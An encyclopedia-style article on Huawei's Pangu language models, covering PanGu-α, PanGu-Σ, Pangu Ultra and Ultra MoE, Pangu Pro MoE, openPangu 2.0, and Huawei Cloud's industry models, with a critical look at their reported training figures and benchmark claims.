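# Huawei's Pangu large language models

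## What Pangu is, and the first models of 2021 to 2023

Pangu is a family of AI models that the Chinese technology company Huawei has developed since 2021 and sells mainly to businesses through its cloud division, Huawei Cloud. It is named after the first being in Chinese creation myth. Most of the language models come from Noah's Ark Lab, a Huawei research laboratory. Huawei trains and runs them on its own Ascend AI chips, which it calls NPUs (neural processing units), while most other laboratories use Nvidia's chips. The early models also used MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training neural networks, a counterpart to the widely used PyTorch.

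Huawei relies on its own hardware largely because of US export restrictions. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a company without a licence. In May and August 2020 it extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and in October 2022 it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Huawei had announced its Ascend chips in October 2018, before these restrictions, but the restrictions left it with few alternatives.

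Training without Nvidia chips was unusual at the time. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, surveyed 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found only three whose developers explicitly reported training without them. Huawei also uses its models to promote its Ascend chips. It presents openPangu, its brand for openly released models, as a reference for other companies that want to use Ascend well, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026).

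### Three sets of names

Huawei has used the Pangu name in three parallel series, and the version numbers of one have nothing to do with those of another.

| Series | What the names stand for | Names and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Research names | Models in technical papers | PanGu-α (April 2021), PanGu-Σ (March 2023), Pangu Ultra, Pangu Ultra MoE and Pangu Pro MoE (2025) |
| Commercial versions | Product generations from Huawei Cloud | 3.0 (July 2023), 5.0 (June 2024), 5.5 (June 2025) |
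| openPangu | Open releases | First models (June 2025), 2.0-Flash (June 2026), 2.0-Pro (July 2026), 2.1-Pro (November 2026) |

One model can appear in more than one row. For example, Pangu Pro MoE came out under the openPangu brand in June 2025. The language model that Huawei Cloud announced as part of version 5.5 has 718 billion parameters, the same number as the model in the Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download under a licence.

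The openPangu series has developed fastest. Huawei released the training code for version 2.0 in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). On 15 November, openPangu-2.1-Pro became available on Huawei Cloud's model-as-a-service (MaaS) platform, where customers pay to use hosted models, as 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) reported. Huawei Cloud withdrew its two hosted 2.0 models on 30 November, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026).

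The Pangu family dates from 25 April 2021, when Huawei introduced the "Pangu series" at its developer conference. The developer site SegmentFault (2021) reproduced the announcement. Some sources give later dates. Huawei Central's *Huawei Cloud ultra-large-scale pre-training model launched at the WAIC 2021* (2021) dates the "official" launch to 8 July 2021, when visitors to a Shanghai conference could try the model. Some reference entries give July 2023, which is the date of version 3.0.

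The April announcement has also caused confusion, because the language model it introduced was probably not PanGu-α, the research model that appeared in the same week. In *Expert Answers*, a post from Huawei Cloud's developer community, HWCloudAI described an image model with 3 billion parameters and a Chinese language model with 100 billion parameters and 40 terabytes of training data. Huawei Cloud had built the language model with the company Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Lab, a research laboratory in Shenzhen. The language model led the CLUE ranking, a set of Chinese language-understanding tests, with 83.046 points against a human level of 85.61. None of these figures fits PanGu-α, and if the two models were separate, the CLUE score doesn't measure PanGu-α's performance.

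### PanGu-α: a dense model on 2,048 chips

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, described three language models with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters (the paper usually rounds the last to 200B). They wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, the 175B model that OpenAI had trained mostly on English. Peng Cheng Lab's *PanGu-α Introduction* credits a joint team led by the lab, with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and MindSpore group and Peking University as the other main members. The training ran on Peng Cheng Lab's computing platform. The provincial government owns Peng Cheng Lab, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

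All three are dense models: every parameter takes part in processing every token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers count training text. During training the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token given those before it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to raise the sum

log p(x₁; θ) + log p(x₂ | x₁; θ) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}; θ).

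The arithmetic a dense model does for each token rises in proportion to its size, so the largest PanGu-α needs roughly 80 times as much as the smallest.

#### The training text

The team started with almost 80 terabytes of raw material and kept 1.1 terabytes. About 65% of that came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 27% from e-books, and the rest from news, encyclopedias and public datasets. The team first filtered the web pages with simple rules, such as dropping any page with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese characters. It then used classifiers to remove spam and low-quality text, and finally removed near-duplicates. To choose between versions of these rules, the team inspected samples by hand and trained a small 350-million-parameter model on 30 gigabytes of the output, keeping the rules that produced the better model.

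One filter deleted every document that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive words", which the team compiled by hand. Zeng and colleagues explain that Common Crawl includes much "harmful or sensitive" material that would mislead the model. They do not break the list down by subject, so it is unclear how much of it was political and how much concerned, say, pornography or gambling. They applied the filter to web pages and e-books but list no such step for the news and encyclopedia text, which had presumably gone through editors already. The filter applied only to the training data and did not check the finished model's output.

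#### Splitting the model across chips

Storing the 207B model takes around 750 gigabytes, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than storage, because the chips must also hold the gradients (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) and the optimizer's records of earlier adjustments. So the team had to split the model across chips, and did so in several ways at once.

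The team first divided the 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers each. The chips in each stage process a batch of text and pass their results to the next stage, and the corrections then travel back in the opposite order. With this method, called pipeline parallelism, chips in different stages exchange data only at the boundaries. Within each stage, the team split the large parameter matrices into eight parts, so that eight chips share every multiplication. One complete copy of the model therefore occupies 16 × 8 = 128 chips, each storing about 6 gigabytes of parameters. The team ran 16 copies side by side on different portions of the text and combined their corrections after each step, a method called data parallelism. Together, the copies used all 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 Ascend 910 chips in the cluster.

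The layout depends on the speed of the connections between chips. Chips in the same server have the fastest connections, so they share the individual multiplications, which need constant communication. Servers in the same rack hold successive stages of the model, and separate racks hold separate copies. Dividing the optimizer's records among the copies saved memory, as did discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them when needed.

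Midway through the run the team cut the cluster to 1,024 chips, because it wanted the other half for different experiments.

#### Results

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Zeng and colleagues report a perplexity of 19.33 for the 2.6B model, 17.69 for the 13B model and 15.59 for the 207B model. They take this as a sign that larger models are better. That is likely true, but the test passages came from Common Crawl, which supplied 63% of the largest model's training mix and only 10% of the mix for the smaller two. Some of the largest model's advantage may therefore come from training on more text of the same kind.

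The team then compared its 2.6B model with CPM, a model of equal size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on 16 Chinese tasks. PanGu-α scored higher on 11 tasks with no worked examples in the prompt (the zero-shot setting) and on 12 with one example. With several examples (the few-shot setting), the team counted 14 wins, but its table shows 13. Some wins were large. On WebQA, a test of factual questions, PanGu-α gave exactly the right answer 24% of the time in the few-shot setting, compared with 4% for CPM. Others were slight, and CPM did better at sorting news headlines and app descriptions. The team attributed the difference mainly to training data. The paper gives two zero-shot accuracies for the 2.6B model on CMRC2019, a sentence-completion test: 61.93% in the comparison with CPM and 68.22% in a comparison with the 13B model. The 13B model scored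 about three points higher than the 2.6B model on average, though it did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These benchmark tables do not include the 207B model, the one that made the headlines. Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with sample poems, summaries, dialogues and fiction, and report that people would accept roughly 90% of its output in those genres, though this is the developers' own judgement of their own samples. Peng Cheng Lab explained that the model's files ran to about a terabyte and that running it on the tests was slow and laborious, and said results would follow. The lab offered the 2.6B and 13B models for download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its page has no download for the largest, so outsiders had little evidence for judging it. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese language equivalent of GPT-3* also noted that the team had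 not tested for the bias and toxicity that researchers had found in GPT-3.

The authors call all three models under-trained, since their errors were still falling when training ended. How much text the largest had read by then is surprisingly hard to establish. The paper states no total, and its tables do not agree on one:

- The quantities in the table of data sources add up to about 258 billion tokens, close to the 250 billion that Peng Cheng Lab gives for the whole corpus.
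- Multiplying each source by the number of passes in the same table yields about 318 billion.
- The training settings (130,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, then 130,000 steps of 1,024, at 1,024 tokens a sequence) come to about 409 billion.

Ding and Xiao, citing the same paper, write that the team stopped after just 40 billion tokens, and they present this as an example of scarce computing power holding back a Chinese model. Both figures could be right if the settings describe a plan that the team cut short. The paper's remark about under-training fits the lower figure better, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten, so no total is safe to quote.

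### PanGu-Σ: a trillion parameters on 512 chips

Two years later, an all-Huawei team tried to enlarge the model without a matching increase in computation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a model with 1.085 trillion parameters in *PanGu-Σ*. They trained it on 329 billion tokens with 512 Ascend 910 chips, a quarter of the number PanGu-α had started with.

PanGu-Σ is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model with many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and they determine most of the computation required. PanGu-Σ has 40 layers. The lower 32 are ordinary dense layers that all text passes through. The upper eight each contain 640 experts of about 210 million parameters, which together account for 1.07 trillion of the model's 1.085 trillion parameters. Each token passes through only one expert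 in each of these eight layers, so the model has about 13 billion active parameters, a little over 1% of the total and about as many as the 13B PanGu-α has. This similarity is deliberate, as Ren and colleagues started with that model's parameters and made every expert a copy of the corresponding part.

#### How a token finds its expert

Most MoE models have a router, a small trainable component that picks experts for each token based on its context. Ren and colleagues instead used domain labels and lookup tables. Their training text covered 40 domains. The four main ones were Chinese, English, a bilingual mix and program code, and the rest were 26 other natural languages, six programming languages, finance, health, law and poetry. Each passage has a domain label, which determines a group of 16 experts in each of the upper layers. A table then assigns each token to one of the 16. The team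 filled in a separate table at random for each domain and layer before training, and never changed them.

For example, when the token for "river" appears in a Chinese text, the table for the first expert layer might send it to the fifth expert in the Chinese group, and the table for the next layer might send it to the twelfth. The token takes the same route every time, whether it appears in a geography text or a story.

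A trainable router can send too much work to a few experts, which makes training unstable. The random tables instead give every expert an equal share of the vocabulary, though the workloads are not quite equal because some tokens are far more common than others. Chips that hold experts for different domains never have to exchange tokens, and developers can add a domain without disturbing the rest. However, the choice of expert cannot depend on context.

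The design also makes it easy to extract a model for one domain. The developers keep the shared layers and that domain's 16 experts per layer, and delete the other experts. Ren and colleagues call this pruning loss-free, and by construction it should be, because the deleted experts never handled that domain's tokens. The extracted model has about 38 billion parameters. It was probably more useful as a product than the full model, since few customers could afford to run a trillion-parameter model. Ren and colleagues also say that the full model is expensive to deploy.

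#### Fitting the training into memory

A model of this size needs about 16 terabytes of memory for its parameters, gradients and optimizer states alone. Huawei's researchers estimated that conventional training would take more than 32 terabytes in total and over 1,000 chips. To train the model on 512 Ascend chips, they moved the optimizer states to the memory of the servers' CPUs, Huawei's Kunpeng 920, which then also had to compute the updates.

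This solved the memory problem but slowed training, because at every step the gradients had to travel over a slow connection to the ordinary processors and the updated parameters had to travel back. The researchers found the speed unacceptable, so they took advantage of the fact that a single batch of text uses only some of the experts. Their method, called Expert Computation and Storage Separation, looks up which experts the batch needs, copies only those to the Ascend chips, and updates only those afterwards. If a batch uses a tenth of the experts, the work falls to about a tenth.

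Ren and colleagues report that training became 6.3 times faster, a figure that others often repeat without its baseline. They describe that baseline in two ways. In the introduction, they call it a model with the same settings "but with MoE architecture", which sounds like a comparison with MoE models in general. In the system section and its chart, they use PanGu-Σ itself, with the optimizer records on the ordinary processors and without the new method. The second description is more specific and more likely to be what they measured. If so, the 6.3 figure shows how far the team reduced a slowdown that its own memory-saving step had caused. It does not compare Ascend with Nvidia chips, or PanGu-Σ with other developers' models.

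The reported absolute speed was 69,905 tokens a second, at which 329 billion tokens would take about 54 days. Yet the run lasted "over 100 days" according to the introduction and "about 100 days" according to a later section. Averaged over 100 days, the system processed about 38,000 tokens a second, a little more than half the reported speed. The reported speed is therefore not an average over the calendar time of the project, and the lower figure is the better one for planning a similar run. The reason for the gap is unclear. Chips may have failed, and the paper stresses recovery from failures and the difficulty of saving 10-terabyte snapshots of the model. The second phase of training, which used all 40 domains, may have run more slowly than the first, or the team may have paused. Without a log of the run, the gap is not evidence that Ascend chips are unreliable.

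Engineers often judge such systems by model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. PanGu-Σ's MFU can be estimated roughly from the numbers above. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the whole cluster performed about 5.5 quadrillion of these operations a second. Huawei advertised a peak of 256 trillion a second for the Ascend 910, or 131 quadrillion for 512 of them. The MFU was therefore around 4%, even at the higher of the two speeds. The chips were evidently idle much of the time because the cluster was so small for a trillion parameters.

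#### What the larger model could do

Ren and colleagues tested the Chinese part of PanGu-Σ on 16 datasets, without worked examples, against ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense 260B model from the Chinese company Baidu. PanGu-Σ scored higher on 11 and averaged 64.62 points to Titan's 60.66. Nearly all of that margin comes from four tests in which the model fills a gap in a passage. On the other 12 datasets, the two models were about level overall, although PanGu-Σ has a twentieth of Titan's active parameters.

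The PanGu-Σ paper also reports a gain of 16 points over the 13B PanGu-α, but this comparison is less reliable than it looks. On three of the gap-filling tests, PanGu-Σ could choose the missing word from those in the passage, a method Titan's developers had also used. The PanGu-α scores come from the earlier paper, where the model had to produce the word unaided.

Huawei briefly tested safety this time. After further training on dialogue data, PanGu-Σ held conversations with itself from 50 opening prompts, and three annotators judged each turn for bias and offensive content, among other things. It scored 0.993 out of 1 on safety, the same as an earlier Huawei chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.

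## Huawei's reports on training the 2025 and 2026 models

Huawei described its next models in three technical papers from April and May 2025, and in a report that accompanied openPangu 2.0 in July 2026. A developer's own report is the best source for a model's design and size, and usually the only source for the speed and stability of training, because outsiders cannot observe the training. It is much weaker evidence of how a model ranks against its rivals, since the developer chooses the tests and the models for comparison and has a commercial interest in the result.

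### Pangu Ultra: a dense model with 94 layers

The Pangu Team's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reports an MFU of 52%, compared with the roughly 4% estimated above for PanGu-Σ.

Much of the effort went into reducing the time that chips spend idle. In pipeline parallelism, the last stage sits idle until the first batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. With eight stages and 16 small batches, the idle share is 7/(7 + 16), or about 30%. The team gave each chip six short pieces of the network instead of one long one, so that work reaches the last chip sooner. This cut the idle share to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%, and raised the MFU to 43%. Further changes, such as letting chips send results while they are still calculating, raised it to 52%. That last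 gain is nine percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms, although the paper calls it a 9% relative improvement.

#### Keeping a deep network stable

Each layer of the network computes a correction, adds it to a running set of numbers, and passes the result to the next layer. If some layers produce unusually large corrections, the gradients fluctuate and the training error can suddenly jump. These jumps, called loss spikes, can do lasting damage to a model, and the risk grows with the number of layers.

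Most language models normalize the running numbers (rescale them to a standard size) before each computation but leave the resulting correction alone. Pangu Ultra normalizes the correction as well, an existing method called sandwich normalization, and makes its starting size depend on the depth of the network:

h ← h + Norm(γ, Layer(Norm(h))), where γ starts at c/√L

Here h stands for the running numbers, L is the number of layers, and γ sets the size of the correction. The constant c is 0.283 for the attention part of a layer, which relates tokens to one another, and 0.432 for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. L independent corrections of equal size add up to about √L times one of them, so dividing the starting size of each by √L keeps their total about the same however deep the network is. With 94 layers, γ for attention starts at about 0.03.

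The team also made the parameters' random starting values smaller. A common choice is to draw them with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), where d is the width of the network, here 12,288. Pangu Ultra uses √(1/(2dL)), where L is the number of layers, which the team calls TinyInit. This reduces the standard deviation from about 0.0057 to 0.00066.

Smaller experiments support both changes. The team trained two 13B models on 300 billion tokens each, and only the one with ordinary normalization had loss spikes. The model with the new method averaged 0.45 on a set of English tests, compared with 0.42 for the other. In a 1.6B model with the full 94 layers, sandwich normalization without the √L factor still produced some spikes. TinyInit raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.473 to 0.502 after 102 billion tokens, but did not change the average on Chinese tests. The full 13.2-trillion-token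 run had no loss spikes. That run alone can't show what would have happened without the changes, but together with the smaller experiments it makes the team's explanation credible.

#### The comparison with rivals

The paper compares Pangu Ultra before its final training with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. After further training on instructions and reasoning, Pangu Ultra is compared with models that include GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2, Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 and DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025. Its scores are close to R1's, at 80.8 to R1's 79.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 91.5 to R1's 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests.

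Some of the larger leads are not credible. On RACE-High, a reading test from Chinese high-school English exams, the paper gives Pangu Ultra 97.0 and Qwen2.5-72B only 50.3. Yet the same team's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) gives the smaller Qwen2.5-32B 93.0 on that test, with the same number of worked examples, so the 72B model's low score almost certainly comes from how the team ran the test. In addition, 13 of Pangu Ultra's 28 scores in that table are whole numbers, when about three would be expected by chance. The team may have rounded them or used small samples of questions.

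### Pangu Ultra MoE: a design chosen by simulation

In May 2025 the team returned to the mixture-of-experts design with Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Its trained router scores 256 experts for each token and selects the eight with the highest scores, whereas PanGu-Σ had assigned tokens to experts with fixed random tables. A shared expert also processes every token.

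A training run of this size costs too much to repeat with different designs, so *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes how the team narrowed the choice in advance. The team first trained models of about 20B parameters and found that 256 experts gave a lower error than 64 or 128, while 512 gave little further improvement. It then tested about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and other settings in a simulator of an Ascend 910B cluster. The simulator adds up the time for calculations, memory access and data transfers, accounts for steps that can overlap, and tries different ways of dividing the model among the chips.

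The chosen design has 61 layers and a width of 7,680. This width is a multiple of 256, so the matrices divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip multiplies, even after the team splits them across several chips. In simulation, the design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. Roughly half of that speedup comes from having fewer layers.

One training step took 17.2 seconds in the real run, while the simulator had predicted 15.5. A small test on 128 chips gave a similar error in the same direction, so the simulator is probably good enough to rank designs by speed. It cannot predict which design will give the best answers, so the team relied on the 20B experiments and a published rule relating width to depth for that.

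#### Reducing communication between experts

The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back. The usual method sends a separate copy of the token to each expert, and many of these copies cross the slower connections between servers.

In Huawei's method, chips in corresponding positions on different servers first exchange their tokens, so that each server gets one copy of each. Each server then passes the tokens to the right experts over its internal connections. With the experts divided among four groups of chips, as in the paper, this cuts the traffic between servers from eight copies of each token to three. The team also scheduled calculations from one batch to run during transfers for another, and reports that 95% of the communication time overlapped with calculation as a result.

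The largest single gain came from getting the servers' ordinary processors to issue instructions faster, because they had been too slow to keep the Ascend chips busy. The team also moved experts between chips during training to even out the work. Limiting the number of tokens per expert is a common shortcut, but the team decided against it because in its tests the limit made the 718B model skip about 8% of expert assignments.

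#### What the 30% MFU means

The paper reports an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before these changes. The formula is:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Each token takes 6 × 39 billion = 234 billion operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter. At the reported 1.46 million tokens a second, the cluster performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. *Pangu Pro MoE* gives a peak of 256 trillion operations a second for an Ascend chip in Huawei's training servers. If Pangu Ultra MoE was trained on the same chips, the cluster's 6,000 chips had a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the MFU was about 22%.

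That is well short of the reported 30%. The rule of six operations leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and this may explain much of the gap. The team may also have assumed a different peak. The same calculation for the earlier system gives about 14%, compared with the reported 18.9%, so both reported figures are higher by the same factor. The relative improvement of nearly 60% is therefore reliable, but the 30% can be compared with another developer's figure only if both counted in the same way.

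#### The claim of parity with DeepSeek R1

Huawei says that Pangu Ultra MoE performs comparably to DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The claim rests on these scores:

| Test | Subject | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| CLUEWSC | Chinese pronouns in context | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| C-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 70.3 | 63.7 |
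| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| MBPP+ | Short Python programs | 81.2 | 81.2 |
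| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.4 | 97.3 |

Pangu Ultra MoE scores higher than R1 on seven tests, the same on two and lower on three, and its average is about one point higher, so "comparable" is a fair description. The team marks only R1's MBPP+ score as coming from its own testing. R1's other eleven scores presumably come from published figures, so the two models may have been tested with different prompts and settings.

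Huawei released a revised version with open weights on 15 October 2025, according to its developer site's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (昇腾社区, 2025). Outsiders can therefore test the model, although Huawei's instructions specify at least 32 Ascend accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

### Pangu Pro MoE: the same number of experts from each group

Pangu Pro MoE, also from May 2025, is much smaller and needs much less computation to run. It has 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active, and Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. Its main new feature is a method for spreading work evenly across chips.

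An ordinary router picks the experts with the highest scores, regardless of which chips they are on. Suppose 24 experts are split evenly across four chips and a token needs eight of them. The router might pick none on the first chip, four on the second, one on the third and three on the fourth. If each expert takes one unit of time, the layer takes four units, because it has to wait for the second chip to run all four of its experts. The first chip is idle during that time.

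Pangu Pro MoE treats the six experts on each chip as a group and picks the best two from every group. Each chip then runs two experts, so the layer takes two units of time. The total work is the same as before.

Some of the unevenness averages out over many tokens, but not all of it. The team simulated choosing eight of 64 experts at random for each token in a batch of 16, with the experts spread over eight chips, and found that some imbalance was almost certain. The actual model also uses eight of 64 experts for each token, but takes one from each of eight groups. This limits its choice, because if the two most suitable experts for a token are in the same group, the model can use only one of them.

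Grouping balances the number of experts that each chip runs, but running times can still differ between chips. In training, the team measured a reduction of more than 50% in these differences.

#### Speed and scores

The team compared the output speed of Pangu Pro MoE with that of dense 32B and 72B-parameter models on Huawei's Ascend 800I A2 hardware, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per token. Pangu Pro MoE produced 1,148 tokens a second per card, against 973 for the 32B model and 583 for the 72B model. In favourable conditions, it reached 1,528 with a method that guesses several tokens ahead.

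These figures are for hundreds of simultaneous requests. With a single request, Pangu Pro MoE was slightly slower than the 32B model. The 18% advantage may also be somewhat too high, because the 32B model took only 86 milliseconds per token in the main test and might have handled more requests within the limit.

The paper says Pangu Pro MoE outperforms Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a dense model with twice as many active parameters. The scores in its table show that the two models are of about the same standard, with different strengths. Pangu is ahead on 10 of 17 tests, with clear leads on GPQA Diamond (73.7 to 68.2) and MMLU-Pro (82.6 to 78.6), but it trails on both programming tests and on both years of AIME.

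### openPangu 2.0: long contexts and agents

Richard Yu (余承东), who heads Huawei's consumer device business, announced openPangu 2.0 on 12 June 2026. It comes in two main sizes, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026). Pro has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and Flash has 92 billion, with 6 billion active. Both can take in 512K tokens at once. Huawei designed them mainly for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with software tools.

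Huawei released Flash on 30 June and Pro, with a technical report, on 31 July. The fullest account of the report is 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). The article gives Flash's size as 9.2 billion parameters, a tenth of the actual size. It also mentions a 3-billion-parameter model for devices with limited resources, and that figure may be too small by the same factor.

Huawei says it pre-trained Pro entirely on Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia hardware, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). 智东西 also describes software for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of the newer 910C chips. Huawei may have used different systems for different stages.

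#### Sparse and sliding-window attention

In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. Near the end of a 512K context, that means about half a million comparisons per token in every layer. openPangu 2.0 has two kinds of layer that need less computation. Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Sparse layers use a quick scoring step to choose a limited number of earlier tokens from anywhere in the text, then run full attention on those alone. Pro has two sliding-window layers for every sparse one.

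The sliding-window layers handle grammar and nearby context, while the sparse layers retrieve distant information, such as an instruction from the start of a long task. According to *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, a conversion of the model for ordinary computers by the outside developer mrexodia, the sparse layers in Flash select 2,048 tokens, or one in 256 at the maximum length. The model still has to score every token to choose them, so computation does not fall by the same factor, and a poor score can make the model miss relevant information. In mrexodia's tests, Flash could find a planted fact in texts of up to 100,000 tokens, about a fifth of the maximum.

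#### Predicting several tokens at once

Language models normally produce one token at a time. openPangu 2.0 uses multi-token prediction, in which three small extra modules predict the three tokens after the next one. The main model checks these predictions together, which takes less time than generating the tokens one by one, and keeps those that match its own output. The speedup depends on how often the predictions are right and on the hardware. mrexodia found that multi-token prediction usually made Flash slightly slower on machines whose processors share a single pool of memory.

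Huawei reports that, on Ascend chips with a 128K context, Pro can generate a token every 9.55 milliseconds at best, and Flash every 5.63. When many users share the system, Pro produces 1,326 tokens a second per chip at 20 milliseconds per token.

#### Training stages

Pre-training used about 34 trillion tokens. The first 25 trillion covered general knowledge, the next 8 trillion emphasized reasoning and programming, and the last 1.4 trillion included long documents and records of agents at work.

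Post-training had three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from example answers. These covered both quick replies and slower, step-by-step reasoning, as 凤凰网科技 reported.
2. Huawei then trained several specialist copies by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The specialists covered reasoning, general questions, agent tasks and programming. Training them separately kept progress in one area from disturbing another.
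3. In on-policy distillation, a single model produced its own answers and learned from the specialists' assessments of them, so that it combined their skills.

#### What Huawei has released and what it compares

The technical report reportedly contains no comparison with other developers' models. Huawei gives scores only for Pro and Flash, and says the models do well on general, reasoning and agent tests. It also acknowledges a clear gap to the best models on complex, real-world software engineering. This admission deserves more weight than the praise because it runs against Huawei's interest. At the June launch, Yu had promised to make Pangu the best model in the world. The successor model, openPangu-2.1-Pro, focuses on agents, programming and faster inference, according to IT之家.

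The training code followed on 28 September 2026. One package covers pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and another covers reinforcement learning. 李 (2026) explains in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* that the second package builds on VERL, an open-source framework, and adapts it to Ascend chips. Its typical uses are mathematical reasoning and writing code over several attempts. Other companies can use this code to train their own models on Ascend chips and check parts of Huawei's method. Neither 李 nor TechNode lists the training data among the released items, and nobody could repeat the original run without it.

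### How much computation the models took

The rule of six operations also gives an estimate for a whole training run: 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For openPangu-2.0-Pro this is 6 × 18 billion × 34 trillion, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135B | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 16.5B | 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
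| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18B | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Flash | 6B | 34 trillion, if it used the full corpus | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The estimates leave out attention between tokens, post-training and failed or experimental runs, so the true totals are higher. They still show that Pangu Ultra took nearly three times as much computation as openPangu-2.0-Pro, although Pro has almost four times as many total parameters and trained on more than twice as much text.

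According to IT之家, Yu said Pro has "only" 505 billion parameters because much of Huawei's computing power goes to other Chinese companies and Huawei keeps a very limited amount for itself. Yu added that computing is expensive and that Huawei was concentrating on response time and throughput.

Huawei may plausibly have been short of chips. At the rate Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, pre-training Pro would have occupied about 6,000 chips for four months. But Huawei had found the capacity for a much larger run a year earlier, so the limit was at least partly due to how it chose to allocate its chips. A shortage of computation also explains the 18 billion active parameters better than the 505 billion total, though a larger total would have required more memory, and therefore more chips, both to train the model and to serve customers.

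## The industry models sold by Huawei Cloud

Huawei Cloud sells Pangu as a range of models for particular industries, only some of which are language models. Zhang Ping'an, then head of Huawei Cloud, said in July 2023 that Pangu was for "reshaping" industries and not for "writing poems", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils updated AI large model* (2023). Individual users had no access to Pangu.

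Huawei explained this choice only briefly in public. In *Shaping the Future beyond Chatbots* (2023), it promised mines and railways safer and more efficient work but said little about why this would earn more than a chatbot. 黄昱's *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了* (2026) traces the strategy to Huawei's existing business of digitalizing industries.

After leaving Huawei, Wang Yunhe, who became director of Noah's Ark Lab in March 2025, described the commercial reasoning more openly in 晚点LatePost's *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026). Wang argued that Pangu could score two points below its rivals on general tests if it scored five points higher on safety. Business customers care about safety, which also suits a model made entirely in China. Wang also recalled proposing a large-model project in 2020 to help Huawei sell computing power, as Nvidia does, but the company rejected it.

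### Pangu 3.0 and its three layers

Huawei Cloud launched Pangu 3.0 on 7 July 2023. The launch announcement, reprinted in HabariLeo's *Reshaping Industries with AI* (2023), describes three layers:

- L0 has five base models, for language, computer vision, multimodal work (such as text combined with images), prediction and scientific computing.
- L1 has models that Huawei has trained further for one industry, such as government, finance, manufacturing, mining or meteorology.
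- L2 has ready-made models for single tasks, such as spotting foreign objects on a conveyor belt or predicting the path of a typhoon.

The costly general training happens once, in L0, and each later model needs only the additional data for its own field. Customers can use Huawei's industry models or train their own from an L0 or L1 model. Customers can run the models in Huawei's public cloud, in a separate zone of it, or partly on their own equipment, which matters to organizations that can't send their data elsewhere. The models came in sizes of 10, 38, 71 and 100 billion parameters.

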